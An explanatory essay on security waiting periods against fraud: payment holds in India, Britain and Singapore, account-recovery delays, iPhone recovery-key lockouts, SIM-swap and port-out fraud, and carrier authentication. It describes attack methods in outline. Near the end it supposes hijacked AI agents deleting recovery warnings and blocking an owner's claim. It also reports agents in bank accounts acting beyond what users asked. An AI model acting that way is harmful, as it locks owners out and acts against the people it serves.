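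The ₹10,000 threshold would have exempted smaller transfers but still covered about 45 per cent of reported frauds and 98.5 per cent of their value.

The weak point was the whitelist, which would have let customers exempt a particular payment or payee. The central bank acknowledged that a fraudster could persuade a victim to use it. A thief inside the account could also have used it to reduce D to zero for a new payee, because the proposal included no wait before an exemption took effect. The central bank had recognised this problem elsewhere in the same paper, where it proposed a 24-hour wait before an elderly customer could opt out of a separate safeguard.

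The paper also listed the cost of changing banks' systems, the conflict with the purpose of instant payments, and confusion among customers who would not know why some transfers took longer. On 23 November 2026 the central bank issued draft rules without the mandatory lag, according to Deccan Chronicle's *RBI Proposes ‘Trusted Person’ Approval For Online Fund Transfers* (2026).

The draft lets any customer nominate a trusted adult to approve transfers above a limit the customer chooses. If that person does not approve within an hour, the bank cancels the payment. The April version would have required a similar check on transfers above ₹50,000 by people aged 70 or over and people with disabilities.

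This check protects the people who use it better than a one-hour lag does. A scammer would have to deceive two people, and a thief acting at night gets nothing if the trusted person is asleep. But an honest payment also fails if that person is asleep or on a plane. The check does not apply to the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), which lets people pay each other instantly from their phones, so a scammer may be able to ask for the money that way. Because the check is voluntary, it will also miss people who never expected a scam.

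*RBI draft*, by the journalist Mithun MK, describes another part of the proposal, a stop switch that blocks all new payments a customer or thief tries to make from the account. This makes R very short for an owner who notices a thief. Turning the switch off requires authentication at least as strong as turning it on, and banks may add a cooling-off period. The public can comment until 14 December 2026, and the central bank proposes to apply most of the rules from July 2027.

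The systems differ in what happens if nobody responds during the wait:

| System | What starts it | Length | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, hold on suspicion | Reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer | Up to the end of the fourth business day | The bank decides whether to pay |
| Singapore, new token | Activating a token | 12 hours | High-risk actions become available |
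| Singapore, rapid draining | More than half of a balance of at least S$50,000 leaving within 24 hours | 24 hours, unless the bank rejects the payment | The bank pays |
| India, April 2026 proposal | A transfer of ₹10,000 or more | 1 hour | The bank pays |
| India, November 2026 draft | A transfer above the customer's chosen limit | Up to 1 hour | The bank cancels the payment |

A bank can also hold money after it arrives. Fraudsters often use mule accounts, which receive stolen money and pass it on. In September 2026, India's central bank proposed letting banks immediately hold fraud-linked sums in suspected mule accounts and give the account holder 20 days to explain, according to Business Standard's *RBI proposes temporary debit holds on suspected money mule accounts* (2026). A victim who discovers the fraud just after paying could then still get her money back, if the fraudster had not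 already moved it.

### What happened to losses

Scam losses in Singapore fell by about 18 per cent, from S$1.1 billion in 2024 to S$913.1 million in 2025, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Scams and Cybercrime Fell by Almost a Quarter in 2025* (2026). The 24-hour hold began only in October 2025, so it can explain little of the fall.

The first half of 2026 is a better test. Losses were S$410.6 million, down 17.9 per cent from S$500.2 million a year earlier, according to Bernama's *Singapore Scam, Cybercrime Cases Fall 17.9 Pct In H1* (2026). The number of scams fell by 14.4 per cent, so the average loss per case fell by only about 4 per cent. However, cases with losses of S$100,000 or more fell by 24.5 per cent, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026). If the hold worked, one would expect the biggest losses to fall more, because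 it protects only accounts with large balances.

Other measures could also have caused this. The police credit several, including orders to Apple, Google and Meta to combat impersonation scams, restrictions on people's access to certain services, and a better system for disrupting scams. The number of scams was already falling before the hold, by 26 per cent in the first half of 2025. The Association of Banks in Singapore says all the major banks' security measures together prevented S$78 million in losses from January to July 2025, which was also before the hold began. The association does not explain how it reached that figure.

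Some scammers have switched from bank transfers to gold. In at least 131 cases in 2025, victims bought gold bars and handed them over, according to The Star's *Singapore scam losses fall to S$913mil in 2025* (2026). Police said that gold is harder for the authorities to trace. Banks' controls may have partly caused this shift, although some of the cases probably happened before October. Victims can also get around the 24-hour hold by withdrawing cash at a branch or machine, which the hold does not cover.

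British figures don't show a fall in losses. The government estimated that scams had cost £460 million in the year before it announced the longer holds. UK Finance put authorised losses at £576.4 million in 2025, the first full year of the rule. The two figures may not cover the same frauds, and losses might have been higher without the rule. The refund scheme also started in the same month as the rule, so a fall would have been hard to attribute to the holds.

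The Financial Conduct Authority asked banks to record why and for how long they delayed each payment, how much it was worth, and whether they eventually made it. It planned to collect some of this data and then consult on permanent monitoring. These records could show how many genuine payments banks hold for each scam they stop, but not whether a customer refused by one bank then paid the scammer through another.

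Singapore's S$50,000 threshold allows a better test of the 24-hour hold, which covers only accounts above it. Police action and controls on technology companies should help customers just below the threshold about as much as those just above it. If the hold works, losses after October 2025 should therefore have fallen further for accounts just above the threshold than for those just below. Banks already have the account records needed to check this.

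## Waiting periods in account recovery

A bank that holds a payment is usually dealing with someone who has logged in, but account recovery is for people who can't. Suppose a woman forgets her email password and drops her phone in a lake, so she can't receive a login code either. A thief also lacks the password and the phone, and he may know her name, birthday and address as well as she does, so the two look the same to the provider.

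An account provider sometimes can't tell whether a person who claims to have forgotten the password is the owner or a thief. Rejecting all such claims would permanently lock honest people out of their mail and photos, but accepting them all would let anyone steal an account. Apple, Google and Microsoft therefore impose a wait in these cases and warn the account's holder, meaning whoever controls the account when the wait starts. If the holder is the real owner, she can object to a thief's claim.

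### What Apple, Google and Microsoft do

Apple first directs people who have forgotten their password to a device on which they are still signed in, or to a phone number it already trusts. Those who have neither and can't prove their identity another way can request account recovery, which takes "several days or more", according to Apple's *If you forgot your password and can’t sign in*. An email arrives within 72 hours with the date when they can expect to regain access, according to an older Apple article, *How to use account recovery*. Apple sometimes shortens the wait for people who can supply a code from their email or their credit card details.

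Signing in during the wait cancels the request. Activity on a device that is still signed in also cancels it, so Apple advises claimants to turn off their other devices. An owner who learns of a stranger's request can cancel it by following the instructions in the email.

Cancelling a recovery request does not always go smoothly. In *Cancel suspicious Account Recovery* (2023), a post on Apple's support forum, a customer described receiving a warning about a request from a faraway place. The customer posted on 16 August, almost four weeks before the wait was due to end on 11 September. The cancellation page showed a message that the account could not be verified. Because the customer was signed in, ordinary use of the account should have cancelled the request under Apple's rules, but the warning left the customer unsure of that.

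Google delays account recovery claims by 6 hours to 30 days, depending on how risky the claim seems, according to its page *Learn why your account recovery request is delayed*. Google alerts the recovery phone and email address on the account, and the holder can deny the claim. A successful login during the wait can also cancel the claim. If nobody objects, Google still has to decide whether the claimant is the owner. If it decides she is, it emails her a password reset link that works for seven days.

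Microsoft imposes a 30-day wait when someone replaces all of an account's security details at once, such as the phone number and backup email address that receive login codes. The details do not change during the wait, according to Microsoft's *Removing a sign-in verification method*. Microsoft sends warnings to the old details, and an owner who did not request the change can sign in and report it, as *What does “Security info change is still pending” mean?* explains. Microsoft will not shorten the wait, but the person who made the request can cancel the request.

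During the wait, whoever is signed in can still read email and buy things from the Microsoft Store, but cannot change the password or the saved credit card. If the owner had turned on two-step verification, which requires a code as well as a password, even email is unavailable, so an owner who loses both her phone and her backup address may spend a month without it. Google also warns that two-step verification can lengthen its wait. Stricter treatment is logical, since a claimant who lacks two credentials is more suspicious than one who lacks only a password, but it penalises people for choosing stronger protection.

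Fastmail, a smaller email provider, waits only 24 hours after a password reset, and only if the device, browser or location is unfamiliar, according to Fastmail's *Account recovery*.

### The same wait in two disputes

These waits work well if the thief is the one making the claim. They work badly if he already has the account and the owner is trying to get it back. Suppose a provider makes every claimant wait seven days and lets the holder object, and someone files a claim on a Monday:

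| Invented case, 7-day wait | Thief files the claim | Owner files the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the account on Monday | Owner | Thief |
| Holder objects on Wednesday | Owner keeps the account | Thief keeps the account |
| Holder never objects | Thief gets the account the next Monday | Owner gets it back the next Monday |
| Effect of a 30-day wait instead | Owner has 23 more days to object | Thief has 23 more days to object and to use the account |

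In both columns, the provider sees someone without credentials claim the account and someone with credentials object. The delay favours whoever holds the account at its start.

When the thief files the recovery claim, the basic condition applies, and the owner keeps her account if N + R < D. When the owner files the claim, the thief keeps the account for at least D longer. If she takes two days to discover that she is locked out and D is seven days, he has the account for nine days in all. He can also object to her claim, and he will probably do so quickly because he expects her to file one.

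Velazco reports in *Thieves took their iPhones. Apple won’t give their digital lives back* that Apple cancels a recovery request if anyone, including a thief, is using the account. A thief may therefore block the owner's request without even noticing it.

The provider has to choose D before it knows which dispute it faces. Suppose it receives F false claims and H honest ones. Let q(D) be the share of targeted owners who fail to object within D days, L the damage from one takeover, and c the cost to an honest claimant of one day's wait. If nobody objects to the honest claims, then

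total cost = F × q(D) × L + H × c × D.

The first part shrinks as the wait grows, because more owners see the warning in time. The second part grows by the same amount every day. Here is how this works out for 1,000 claims, of which 100 are false:

| Wait (invented numbers) | Takeovers | Days waited by the 900 honest claimants | Extra days waited for each further takeover prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
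| 7 days | 20 | 6,300 | |
| 14 days | 10 | 12,600 | 630 |
| 21 days | 7 | 18,900 | 2,100 |

The second week is worthwhile only if a takeover does more harm than 630 days of waiting. The third week is much harder to justify, because most owners who will read the warning have read it by then.

The cost c also varies widely. Someone who wants to look at an old holiday album can easily wait a month. If a thief is reading a woman's mail and resetting her other passwords, each day of waiting may harm her more than the last. A provider would like to give her a short wait, but it can't easily tell that she is the victim. According to Google's *Why your account recovery request is delayed*, the company delays a claim when something about it is unusual. If a woman has just been robbed on holiday and files her claim from a borrowed phone in a hotel, the claim looks very unusual, so she may face a long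 wait when she urgently needs her account back.

Apple, Google and Microsoft know how many recovery requests their customers cancel as fraudulent and how many legitimate account owners give up before the waiting period ends, but their explanations of the waiting periods include neither figure.

### The recovery-key lockouts

Some victims of the iPhone passcode thefts faced an extreme version of this problem. In 2020, Apple had introduced an optional recovery key, a 28-character code, to protect accounts from online hackers. Setting one up turns off Apple's standard account recovery, and the owner then needs both the key and her trusted phone number to reset a forgotten password.

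The recovery key was mainly meant to defeat SIM swaps, in which an attacker moves a victim's phone number to his own SIM card and receives her codes. The codes might otherwise let him reset her password, but he can't do that without the key. This protects her even if she doesn't object to the reset or notice the attack.

But a thief who had the phone and its passcode, perhaps after watching the owner type it, could turn on the recovery key himself. If the owner already had a key, he could replace it without knowing the old 28-character code. Either change took effect immediately and left the owner unable to request account recovery.

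Tsai's *iPhone Thieves Locking Users Out of Their Apple Accounts* (2023) quotes the Wall Street Journal's report on Greg Frasca, whose phone was stolen in a Chicago bar in October 2022. The thieves changed his Apple account password and enabled a recovery key. The account held the only copies of eight years of photos of his daughters. He offered to fly from Florida to Apple's headquarters to prove who he was, or to pay $10,000, but six months later he was still locked out.

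A pickpocket in Arizona stole the phone of Michael Mathews, who ran a technology consulting firm in Minnesota, on December 23, 2023. Thieves reset his recovery key, according to Local News Matters. He lost access to two terabytes of data, including tax returns and research for his work, and says the firm had to close. He sued Apple in January 2025 for the data and at least $5 million. By April his lawyer had taken on ten more clients with similar complaints. In June a judge let his claim for emotional distress continue but did not find Apple liable (Mealey's, *Emotional Distress Claim Over Hacked Apple Account Again Survives Dismissal*, 2025).

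Owners can also lock themselves out. Velazco interviewed Max Gehman, who had set up a recovery key of his own and lost the slip of paper he had written it on. After people he met in Austin used his phone to drain his bank account, he could not get back into his Apple Account.

Commentators disagreed about whether Apple could help if it wanted to. Adam Engst, who writes about Apple, thought the recovery key encrypted the data in a way Apple could not undo, so proof of identity would not help. Tsai doubted this, because Apple offers the same privacy through a separate setting, Advanced Data Protection, which would be pointless if the recovery key already provided it. Velazco's reporting supports Tsai. Apple holds a copy of the keys to some customers' data, and Mathews had not turned on Advanced Data Protection. His lawyer says Apple has never claimed to be unable to return the files.

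Apple's refusal therefore looks like a policy, at least in cases like his. The company has not explained it in detail, but an obvious argument for it is that a recovery key protects an owner because nobody can talk Apple into ignoring it. If staff could make an exception for a man with a driving licence and a sympathetic story, an impostor could get the same exception with a forged licence and the same story.

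### Schneier's eight hours and Apple's one

The security researcher Bruce Schneier called the iPhone recovery key a good example of a security feature that can sometimes harm security. In *Using the iPhone Recovery Key to Lock Owners Out of Their iPhones* (2023), he wrote that Apple's obvious fix was to redesign its recovery system, and suggested an eight-hour delay before anyone could change the key.

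An eight-hour waiting period would have helped an owner who noticed the theft immediately and still knew her password, but it might have been too short for one who went to bed without noticing.

Since January 2024, Apple's Stolen Device Protection has required anyone changing the recovery key away from familiar places to pass a Face ID or Touch ID scan, wait an hour, and then pass a second scan. The delay is much shorter than Schneier's eight hours, but the second scan still stops a thief who has left with the phone.

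This feature prevents new lockouts but does not restore accounts that are already locked. When a customer named Yang sued Apple in March 2024, his complaint accepted that the feature may greatly reduce permanent lockouts but said some customers would still need Apple's help to recover their accounts, according to Communications Litigation Today's *Apple user sues to recover AppleID access after his account was hacked* (2024). Apple still warns that anyone who sets up a recovery key and can't provide it will lose the account permanently.

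Some people worry more about a security feature locking them out than about theft. In *iOS 26.4* (2026), Tsai planned to opt out of Stolen Device Protection because his iPhone had wrongly locked him out before, and he thought the feature "more likely to burn me than save me". That may be a reasonable judgement for someone who seldom takes his phone to crowded bars.

The problem extends beyond Apple. In a comment on Schneier's post, Roger Grimes, who wrote a book on hacking multifactor authentication, described thieves who take over social media accounts and turn on two-step verification to keep the owners out. He said hundreds of victims had written to him over the years, and he had never heard of one who got the account back. People who recover their accounts easily have no reason to write to him, so the success rate is surely above zero.

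### Evidence from before the takeover

To tell an account's owner from a thief, a provider needs evidence that the thief could not change after getting in. The best evidence usually dates from before the dispute, when nobody had a reason to lie.

When someone changes the recovery phone or email on a Google account, Google may keep sending codes to the previous one for seven days, according to Google's *Set up recovery options*. A new recovery phone number can also take up to seven days to take effect. If a thief replaces a woman's number on Monday and she discovers the lockout on Thursday, she may still be able to receive a code on her old number and take the account back. If she discovers it ten days after the change, the old number may no longer work.

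A grace period like this is a security delay on the change of details, so the basic condition applies with D equal to seven days. It favours the person who held the account before the change, so it helps an owner who has just lost her account. It works well alongside a wait on recovery, which favours the current holder and so protects an owner who still has her account.

Microsoft gives owners longer. If someone removes a single sign-in method, it keeps working for 30 days, and the owner can cancel the removal, according to Microsoft's *What does "Scheduled for removal" mean?*.

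But a grace period protects old contact details even if they belong to a thief. After recovering his Microsoft account through a form, Balaji VG (2026) had to wait a month to delete the hacker's email address from it. He complained in *why do i need to wait a month to remove a hackers* that the hacker had removed his details without any wait. If Microsoft's usual rule applied, the hacker could have kept using that address to verify a login for the whole month, but would also have needed a way past the password.

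A provider could avoid this by giving more weight to long-standing account details than to recently added ones. Similarly, Google disables a sign-in method it finds suspicious, then deletes it unless the owner confirms within 30 days that she added it. This removes a thief's phone number even if the owner never reads the warning, though it might also remove a genuine one.

A person whom the owner named in advance can also provide evidence. Apple lets customers choose up to five recovery contacts, who can get a six-digit code for a locked-out owner but cannot see the owner's account. Apple recommends recovery contacts for people who worry that someone might change their password without permission.

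Google allows up to ten recovery contacts. According to Google's *Add, manage & use recovery contacts*, the locked-out owner gets a number and gives it to her contact, who has 15 minutes to pick it out from three on his own screen. If the contact is her brother and he recognises her voice on the phone, he has checked something a thief can't fake with a stolen password, though a good voice clone might fool him.

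A thief could try to name an accomplice as a recovery contact. Google therefore makes new contacts wait seven days before they can help, and nobody can add a contact while locked out or during a recovery. A contact can also betray the owner, as an ex-husband might. If Google needs more proof after a contact has vouched for someone, it delays the recovery and alerts the account, so the real owner can deny the request.

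The most flexible remedy is human review. Lorrie Cranor, who directs Carnegie Mellon University's security and privacy institute, told Velazco that Apple could compare a claimant's information with what the customer provided at sign-up and ask for a police report of the theft. Frasca and Mathews would probably have passed such a check easily. It would also have helped Apple decide between the claimant and the person holding the account, because a thief who objected would have to produce documents too.

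But reviewers are expensive, and people can fool them. Microsoft forbids its support staff to send password-reset links or change account details, presumably to prevent such deception. Some accounts also contain nothing a reviewer could check. If someone opened an email account under an invented name, their passport can't show that they own it.

A review would be most useful where the loss is large and the account has a long history under a real name. A wait of a few weeks would do little harm to someone like Frasca, who had already been locked out for six months. It would also give the real owner time to object if the claimant were an impostor. Apple could send a warning to the phone number and email address that were on the account before the recovery key changed.

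Freezing the account during a dispute would also help, since the thief couldn't use it while the owner waited. But if a claim alone could freeze an account, anyone could shut a stranger out of her email by filing one every month. A provider would first need some evidence, such as a recent change to all the recovery details, which is what triggers Microsoft's partial freeze.

### When an agent can object

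An AI agent that manages a user's mailbox may read a recovery warning before she does. If the agent works properly, it could deny a thief's claim while she sleeps. But a hijacked agent could request new recovery details in her name and delete the warning. If she was then locked out and filed her own claim, the agent could deny that too.

Even an agent that hasn't been hijacked could block an account owner's recovery. Suppose she has lost her password and phone and asks Apple to recover her account, while an agent on an old laptop at home keeps using it. Apple treats activity on a signed-in device as a sign that the owner still has access, so the agent's activity might cancel each request she makes.

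The provider must therefore be able to tell a user's objection from her agent's. It could mark agents' sessions and ignore their routine activity when deciding whether the user is present. An agent's objection could pause a recovery claim for a day, giving the user time to check it. To end the claim or approve a change, she would have to supply something the agent does not have, such as a face scan. An agent should be able to pause each claim only once, or a hijacked agent could keep its user locked out by objecting every day.

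## Delays after a SIM swap or a number transfer

Many providers send account recovery codes and warnings to the owner's phone number, and a thief can take over that number without touching the phone. The Federal Communications Commission, the American telecoms regulator, describes two ways of doing this.

In a SIM swap, a thief persuades the victim's mobile carrier to move her service to a phone he holds (FCC, 2021). The network uses the SIM, a small card or its digital equivalent, to identify which phone has her number. Once the carrier links her number to his SIM, he receives her calls and texts. In port-out fraud, the thief poses as the victim to open an account with a different carrier and has her number moved there. Such a request looks routine because customers often keep their number when they change carriers.

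Suppose a thief who has taken over a woman's phone number already knows her bank password. He logs in, the bank texts a code to her number, and he types it in. The bank also texts a warning about the new login, but he receives that too. Text messages are no longer an independent channel, even though the bank sent both to the right number.

The owner's phone loses its signal, which may be her only clue. She may miss it at home, because the phone still works on Wi-Fi, as PhoneArena points out. N could then be several hours. R also grows, since she can't call the bank from her own number. After a port-out it may grow further, because her old carrier has to get the number back from another company.

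### The takeover of the SEC's X account

On 9 January 2024, an attacker used a SIM swap to take over the X account of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. Investors were waiting for the agency to decide whether to allow exchange-traded funds that hold bitcoin.

The attacker took control of the phone number linked to the SEC's X account and then reset the account's password, according to Inquirer Business' *US SEC blames 'SIM swapping' for its X account hack*. The SEC (2024) says he got into the account shortly after 4 p.m. At 4:11 he posted a false announcement that the agency had approved bitcoin funds, and about two minutes later he posted "$BTC". He deleted only the second post. The price of bitcoin jumped briefly. The agency approved the funds the next day.

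The false post was public immediately, but the SEC needed two days and its carrier's help to determine that a SIM swap had caused it, according to Axios' *SEC says "SIM swap" attack behind recent social media hack* (2024). The attacker had obtained the number through the carrier.

*Wyden, Lummis Urge Investigation into Hack of SEC Social Media Account* (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, 2024) reports that two senators asked the SEC's inspector general to investigate the agency's apparent failure to follow good security practice. X had said that the account did not have two-factor authentication turned on. A code sent by text would also have gone to the attacker, but an authenticator app or a security key would probably have kept him out.

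A delay could have helped here only before the false post went up, because traders could act on the post within seconds and deleting it could not undo their trades. If X sent its reset code by text, the carrier could have stopped the attacker from resetting the password that afternoon by waiting a day before delivering texts to the new SIM.

### How carriers checked callers in 2019

In *An Empirical Study of Wireless Carrier Authentication for SIM Swaps*, Lee, Kaiser and colleagues at Princeton University used prepaid accounts to test the checks carriers make before a SIM swap. They opened 50 accounts, ten each at AT&T, T-Mobile, Tracfone, US Mobile and Verizon, according to 9to5Mac. Between May and July 2019, they phoned the carriers and asked for a SIM swap on every account.

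Computer Weekly's *Four-fifths of SIM-swap fraud attempts successful* reports that about four-fifths of the SIM-swap attempts succeeded. All ten attempts at each of AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon worked, so roughly half worked at the other two carriers.

All five carriers relied on questions that an attacker could easily get around. Some questions were about recent payments or calls. An attacker can buy a top-up for the victim's number, or trick her into calling a particular number, and then use those details to answer. Lee and colleagues found that he could usually concentrate on the weakest check and bypass the rest. Some carriers approved a swap even after the caller had given several wrong answers.

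The researchers also examined 140 websites and online services and found that 17 had no protection against someone who had taken over a user's number, according to Boing Boing's *Carriers ignore studies that show they suck at preventing SIM-swap attacks* (2020). The researchers had warned the carriers, but four of the five had not fixed their checks when the study came out.

The sample was small and covered only prepaid accounts. The team also looked at a few postpaid accounts, but too informally to give a success rate. Still, if all ten attempts succeed at a carrier, its checks are weak.

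Those results are seven years old. One of the carriers, T-Mobile, said in 2026 that successful SIM swaps against its customers had fallen by more than 99 per cent since 2022, according to EconoTimes' *T-Mobile Reports More Than 99% Fewer Successful Customer SIM-Swap Attacks*. The company credits identity checks and two settings, SIM Protection and Port-Out Protection. It also gave nearly all its staff physical security keys, which matters because a thief with an employee's login may not need to fool anyone on the phone.

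The figures come from T-Mobile's internal data, and the article does not give the number of attacks in either year. If the company is right, stricter checks prevented most SIM swaps at T-Mobile without a general waiting period.

### India's waits

Since 1 July 2024, the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) has barred anyone from transferring a number to another carrier within seven days of a SIM swap or replacement, so a thief who takes a number this way cannot transfer it immediately. Carriers must refuse to issue the Unique Porting Code needed for a transfer until the seven days are over, as TRAI's *The implementation of the Telecommunication Mobile Number Portability (Ninth Amendment) Regulations, 2024* (2024) explains. TRAI's draft, *Telecommunication Mobile Number Portability (Ninth Amendment) Regulations, 2023* (2023), had proposed ten days.

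The seven-day bar keeps the number with the carrier that the victim knows, so she can ask that carrier to cancel the thief's SIM and give her a new one. It doesn't stop the thief from receiving codes in the meantime, because he already has the number. Like Apple's one-hour delay on a password change, the bar keeps R short by preserving the owner's means of responding.

TRAI's *Telecommunication Mobile Number Portability (Ninth Amendment) Regulations, 2024* (2024) define a SIM swap as the replacement of a lost or non-working card. That covers the usual story a thief tells the carrier, but it may not cover a customer who replaces a working card, for example to get an eSIM.

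Indian carriers also pause text messages to a replacement SIM, generally for 24 hours, so a thief who swaps a woman's SIM at 10 p.m. can't receive her bank's codes by text until 10 p.m. the next day. By then she has probably noticed that her phone has no service. The pause doesn't help if the bank will read the code aloud in a phone call, so it has to cover every way of sending a code to the number.

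### The American rules

In November 2023 the American regulator, the FCC, adopted *Protecting Consumers from SIM-Swap and Port-Out Fraud* (2023), which requires carriers to use secure methods to confirm a customer's identity before they change her SIM. Carriers may not rely on easily found biographical details, account information, recent payments or call records, which rules out the kind of question that failed in the Princeton test. Staff must not be able to see a customer's protected information until she has passed the check.

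Carriers must also notify the customer of a SIM change request before carrying it out. A text sent after the change would go to the thief's phone instead of the owner's. But the rules set no minimum wait between the notice and the change. If the carrier sends a text at 2:00 and moves the number at 2:01, D is one minute.

The third main protection is an account lock, which lets customers block SIM changes and transfers altogether. A lock has no time limit, so it protects an owner who is asleep or camping. It fails if a thief can remove it in the same phone call he makes to request the new SIM. Removing the lock needs protection at least as strong as the lock itself, as with an exchange's address allowlist.

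The FCC let carriers choose their security methods, partly because criminals adapt and a fixed list could show them what to get around. A carrier can therefore still delay requests it considers risky.

None of these requirements was binding as of June 2026. Three days before the original deadline of 8 July 2024, the regulator postponed all the rules until the Office of Management and Budget, which reviews federal paperwork requirements, had approved the parts that involve collecting information (TLP, *FCC Amends SIM Swapping/Port-Out Fraud Compliance Date*, 2024). The budget office approved those parts on 15 January 2025. In *CPNI, Privacy, Cyber Security, and TCPA Update*, Heitmann and Pringle (2025) expected the rules to take effect within about 90 days, once the regulator published a notice.

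More than a year later, eCFR's *Privacy of Customer Information*, the government's online edition of the regulations, still said that carriers did not have to comply with the SIM-change rules. It had no text where the rules on notices and locks would go. Carriers may offer these protections anyway, as T-Mobile does, but customers can't assume that theirs does.

An older rule requires carriers to tell customers immediately when someone changes an account's password or address. Carriers may not send this notice to the new contact details. If they use a postal or email address, it must have been on the account for at least 30 days, so a thief who has just added his own email address won't receive the warning there. But the rule also allows carriers to send a text or voicemail to the customer's phone number, which would go to the thief if he had already swapped her SIM.

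### When a bank asks about the SIM

A bank can protect a customer from a SIM swap even if her carrier has been fooled, because the carrier has a record of when it last changed her SIM. Before making a payment, the bank can check this with the carrier and refuse or hold the payment if the change is recent.

In 2019, researchers at the security company Kaspersky described a system in Mozambique that checks for recent SIM swaps before a bank transfer goes through. When a customer, or a thief with her password, requests a transfer online, the bank's computer sends the carrier the phone number on the account and a period to check. The carrier's computer checks whether the SIM has changed within that period and answers yes or no. If it has changed, the bank blocks the payment or asks for other proof of identity. Otherwise, the payment continues as usual. Most banks used a period of 48 hours, and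 some used 72.

Kaspersky researchers reported that SIM-swap fraud almost disappeared at the banks that used the check. The result is encouraging, but there was no comparison group, and some thieves may have turned to banks without the check.

Let W be the period that the bank asks about. If a thief tries to make a payment A hours after the swap, he has to wait another W − A hours. The delay therefore starts when the carrier changes the SIM, even if he contacts the bank much later, and the owner keeps her money if

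N + R < W,

with N measured from the SIM change. Suppose he swaps her SIM at 8 p.m. on Friday and the bank uses 72 hours. If he requests a transfer at 8:20 p.m., the bank refuses it, and it will go on refusing until 8 p.m. on Monday. She wakes on Saturday to a phone without service, borrows her neighbour's phone and has the bank freeze her account by noon. N + R is 16 hours.

A three-day delay would be far too short for many quiet attacks, but a SIM swap cuts off the owner's phone service, so she is likely to notice within a day or so even if no warning reaches her. Someone who hijacks her AI agent leaves her phone working, so she gets no such clue.

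A bank that asks the carrier whether a customer's SIM has changed recently also needs to delay changes to the phone number on the account. Otherwise, a thief who can log in could replace the customer's number with his own, and the carrier would report no recent change because he has had his SIM for years. The bank also has to treat a transfer to a new carrier (a port-out) as a recent SIM change, or a thief could use one to avoid the check.

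Sometimes the bank can't get an answer from the carrier, because the carrier's system is down or the two have no agreement. If the bank then lets the payment through, D is zero for every customer of that carrier. Holding the payment is safer, but an outage at one large carrier could delay payments for millions of people.

| Protection | What starts it | How long it lasts | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
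| India, bar on transfers | SIM swap or replacement | 7 days | Moving the number to another carrier |
| India, pause on texts | SIM replacement | Generally 24 hours | Receiving codes by text |
| US, notice before a SIM change (not binding as of June 2026) | Request for a new SIM | No minimum wait | Nothing, unless the owner responds in time |
| US, account lock (not binding as of June 2026) | The customer turns it on | Until she turns it off | SIM changes and transfers |
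| Mozambique, banks' SIM check | Recent SIM change | 48 or 72 hours | Payments from the bank account |

### Using one company's records to start another's delay

The cryptocurrency exchanges lock withdrawals after someone changes a setting at the exchange itself, but the bank's check starts a delay because of a change at the phone carrier. This is useful because a thief with the right password and code may do nothing that the bank could recognise as suspicious. The only visible sign of the attack is then in the carrier's records.

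The same method could work elsewhere. For example, an email provider could tell a woman's brokerage that someone had just recovered her mailbox. The brokerage could then delay withdrawals for a few days, even if it had itself seen only an ordinary password reset.

Such a signal is hard for a thief to suppress because he would have to alter the company's records, and he is only impersonating one of its customers. But it requires companies to share customer information. The bank rarely needs more than a yes-or-no answer, which reveals less than the exact date of a SIM change.

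The carrier makes the mistake, but the bank or its customer often bears the loss. A bank that has to refund victims has a reason to pay for the check, while a carrier may have little reason to offer it for free.

### What the delays cost people who have lost a phone

The FCC says the vast majority of requests for a new SIM are legitimate, and it worries that obstacles to these requests could leave customers without service, including access to emergency services.

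Suppose a woman on holiday drops her phone in a harbour and buys a new phone and a replacement SIM that afternoon. Under India's rules, she can't receive text messages until the next day, so she can't log in to services that text her a code. If her bank also blocks transfers for 72 hours, she can't transfer the deposit for her next apartment. She probably won't mind waiting a week before she can change carriers.

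The number of honest customers affected depends on which payments the bank blocks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that carriers replace 100,000 SIMs in a month and 100 of the requests are fraudulent. If the bank blocks all transfers for 72 hours after a replacement, and one honest customer in ten tries to make one in that time, it blocks about 10,000 honest payments to stop 100 thefts, or 100 for each theft. If it blocks only payments to new payees, and one honest payment in 20 goes to a new payee, it blocks about five for each theft. The second rule is much better because it still stops nearly all the thefts, since a thief almost always has to pay someone the customer has never paid before.

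Banks can further reduce the inconvenience to customers by accepting proof of identity that doesn't depend on the phone number, such as a passport shown at a branch. A scan in the bank's app is less useful because the customer has usually lost the app along with the phone.

A victim of a SIM swap can also face the delay twice. To return her number, the carrier has to link it to a new SIM, and the bank sees another recent change. If she gets the number back on Sunday, a simple 72-hour rule would block her payments until Wednesday. The carrier could prevent the second delay by telling the bank that the latest change reversed a fraud, if it had checked her identity more carefully than it checked the thief's.

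A warning is dangerous for some customers. American law lets survivors of domestic abuse separate their phone line from an account they share with the abuser, who may be the account holder. Since July 2024, carriers have not had to send the usual notice of an account change if it is part of such a separation, according to the eCFR. If carriers had to warn the account holder and allow a day for objections, an abuser who held the account could learn that the survivor was leaving and block the change.

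## AI agents inside bank accounts and wallets

A SIM swap works because a phone company mistakes a thief for the customer. In 2026 American banks faced a related problem, because some of the logins to customers' accounts came from programs. Most of these programs were personal AI agents that customers had given their passwords to.

Such agents had just reached ordinary consumers. *Banks Are Freaking Out Over Personal AI Agents Accessing Customer Accounts* (Barmann, 2026) linked the banks' problem to the growing popularity of agents like Meta's Muse. OpenAI's competing agents, Dots, can browse the web, send email and buy things through any accounts the user connects, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (2026).

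### What the banks found

Citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* (Axios, 22 October) that major American banks had detected unauthorised agents in customers' accounts. The agents had usually logged in with the customer's credentials and permission, which breaks most banks' rule that a human must log in. In CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, Mills said the banks had not had a chance to vet these agents.

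Some agents phoned call centres or seemed to do things their users had not asked for. Attackers may have hijacked the agents, or the agents may have misunderstood their users or followed instructions that the bank couldn't see. Mills reported no theft. Her sources said Morgan Stanley had begun blocking outside agents, but a spokesperson said the bank had not observed any "rogue AI agents" on its platforms.

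Many banks cannot tell whether a customer directed her agent's actions. An executive at one bank told Mills that it struggles to distinguish an agent the customer has authorised from one that has gone rogue and got into her account.

A good argument for a security delay is that the bank doesn't have to work out which payments the customer wanted, as it would if it tried to block only the unwanted ones. The customer already knows, and a fixed wait gives her time to object.

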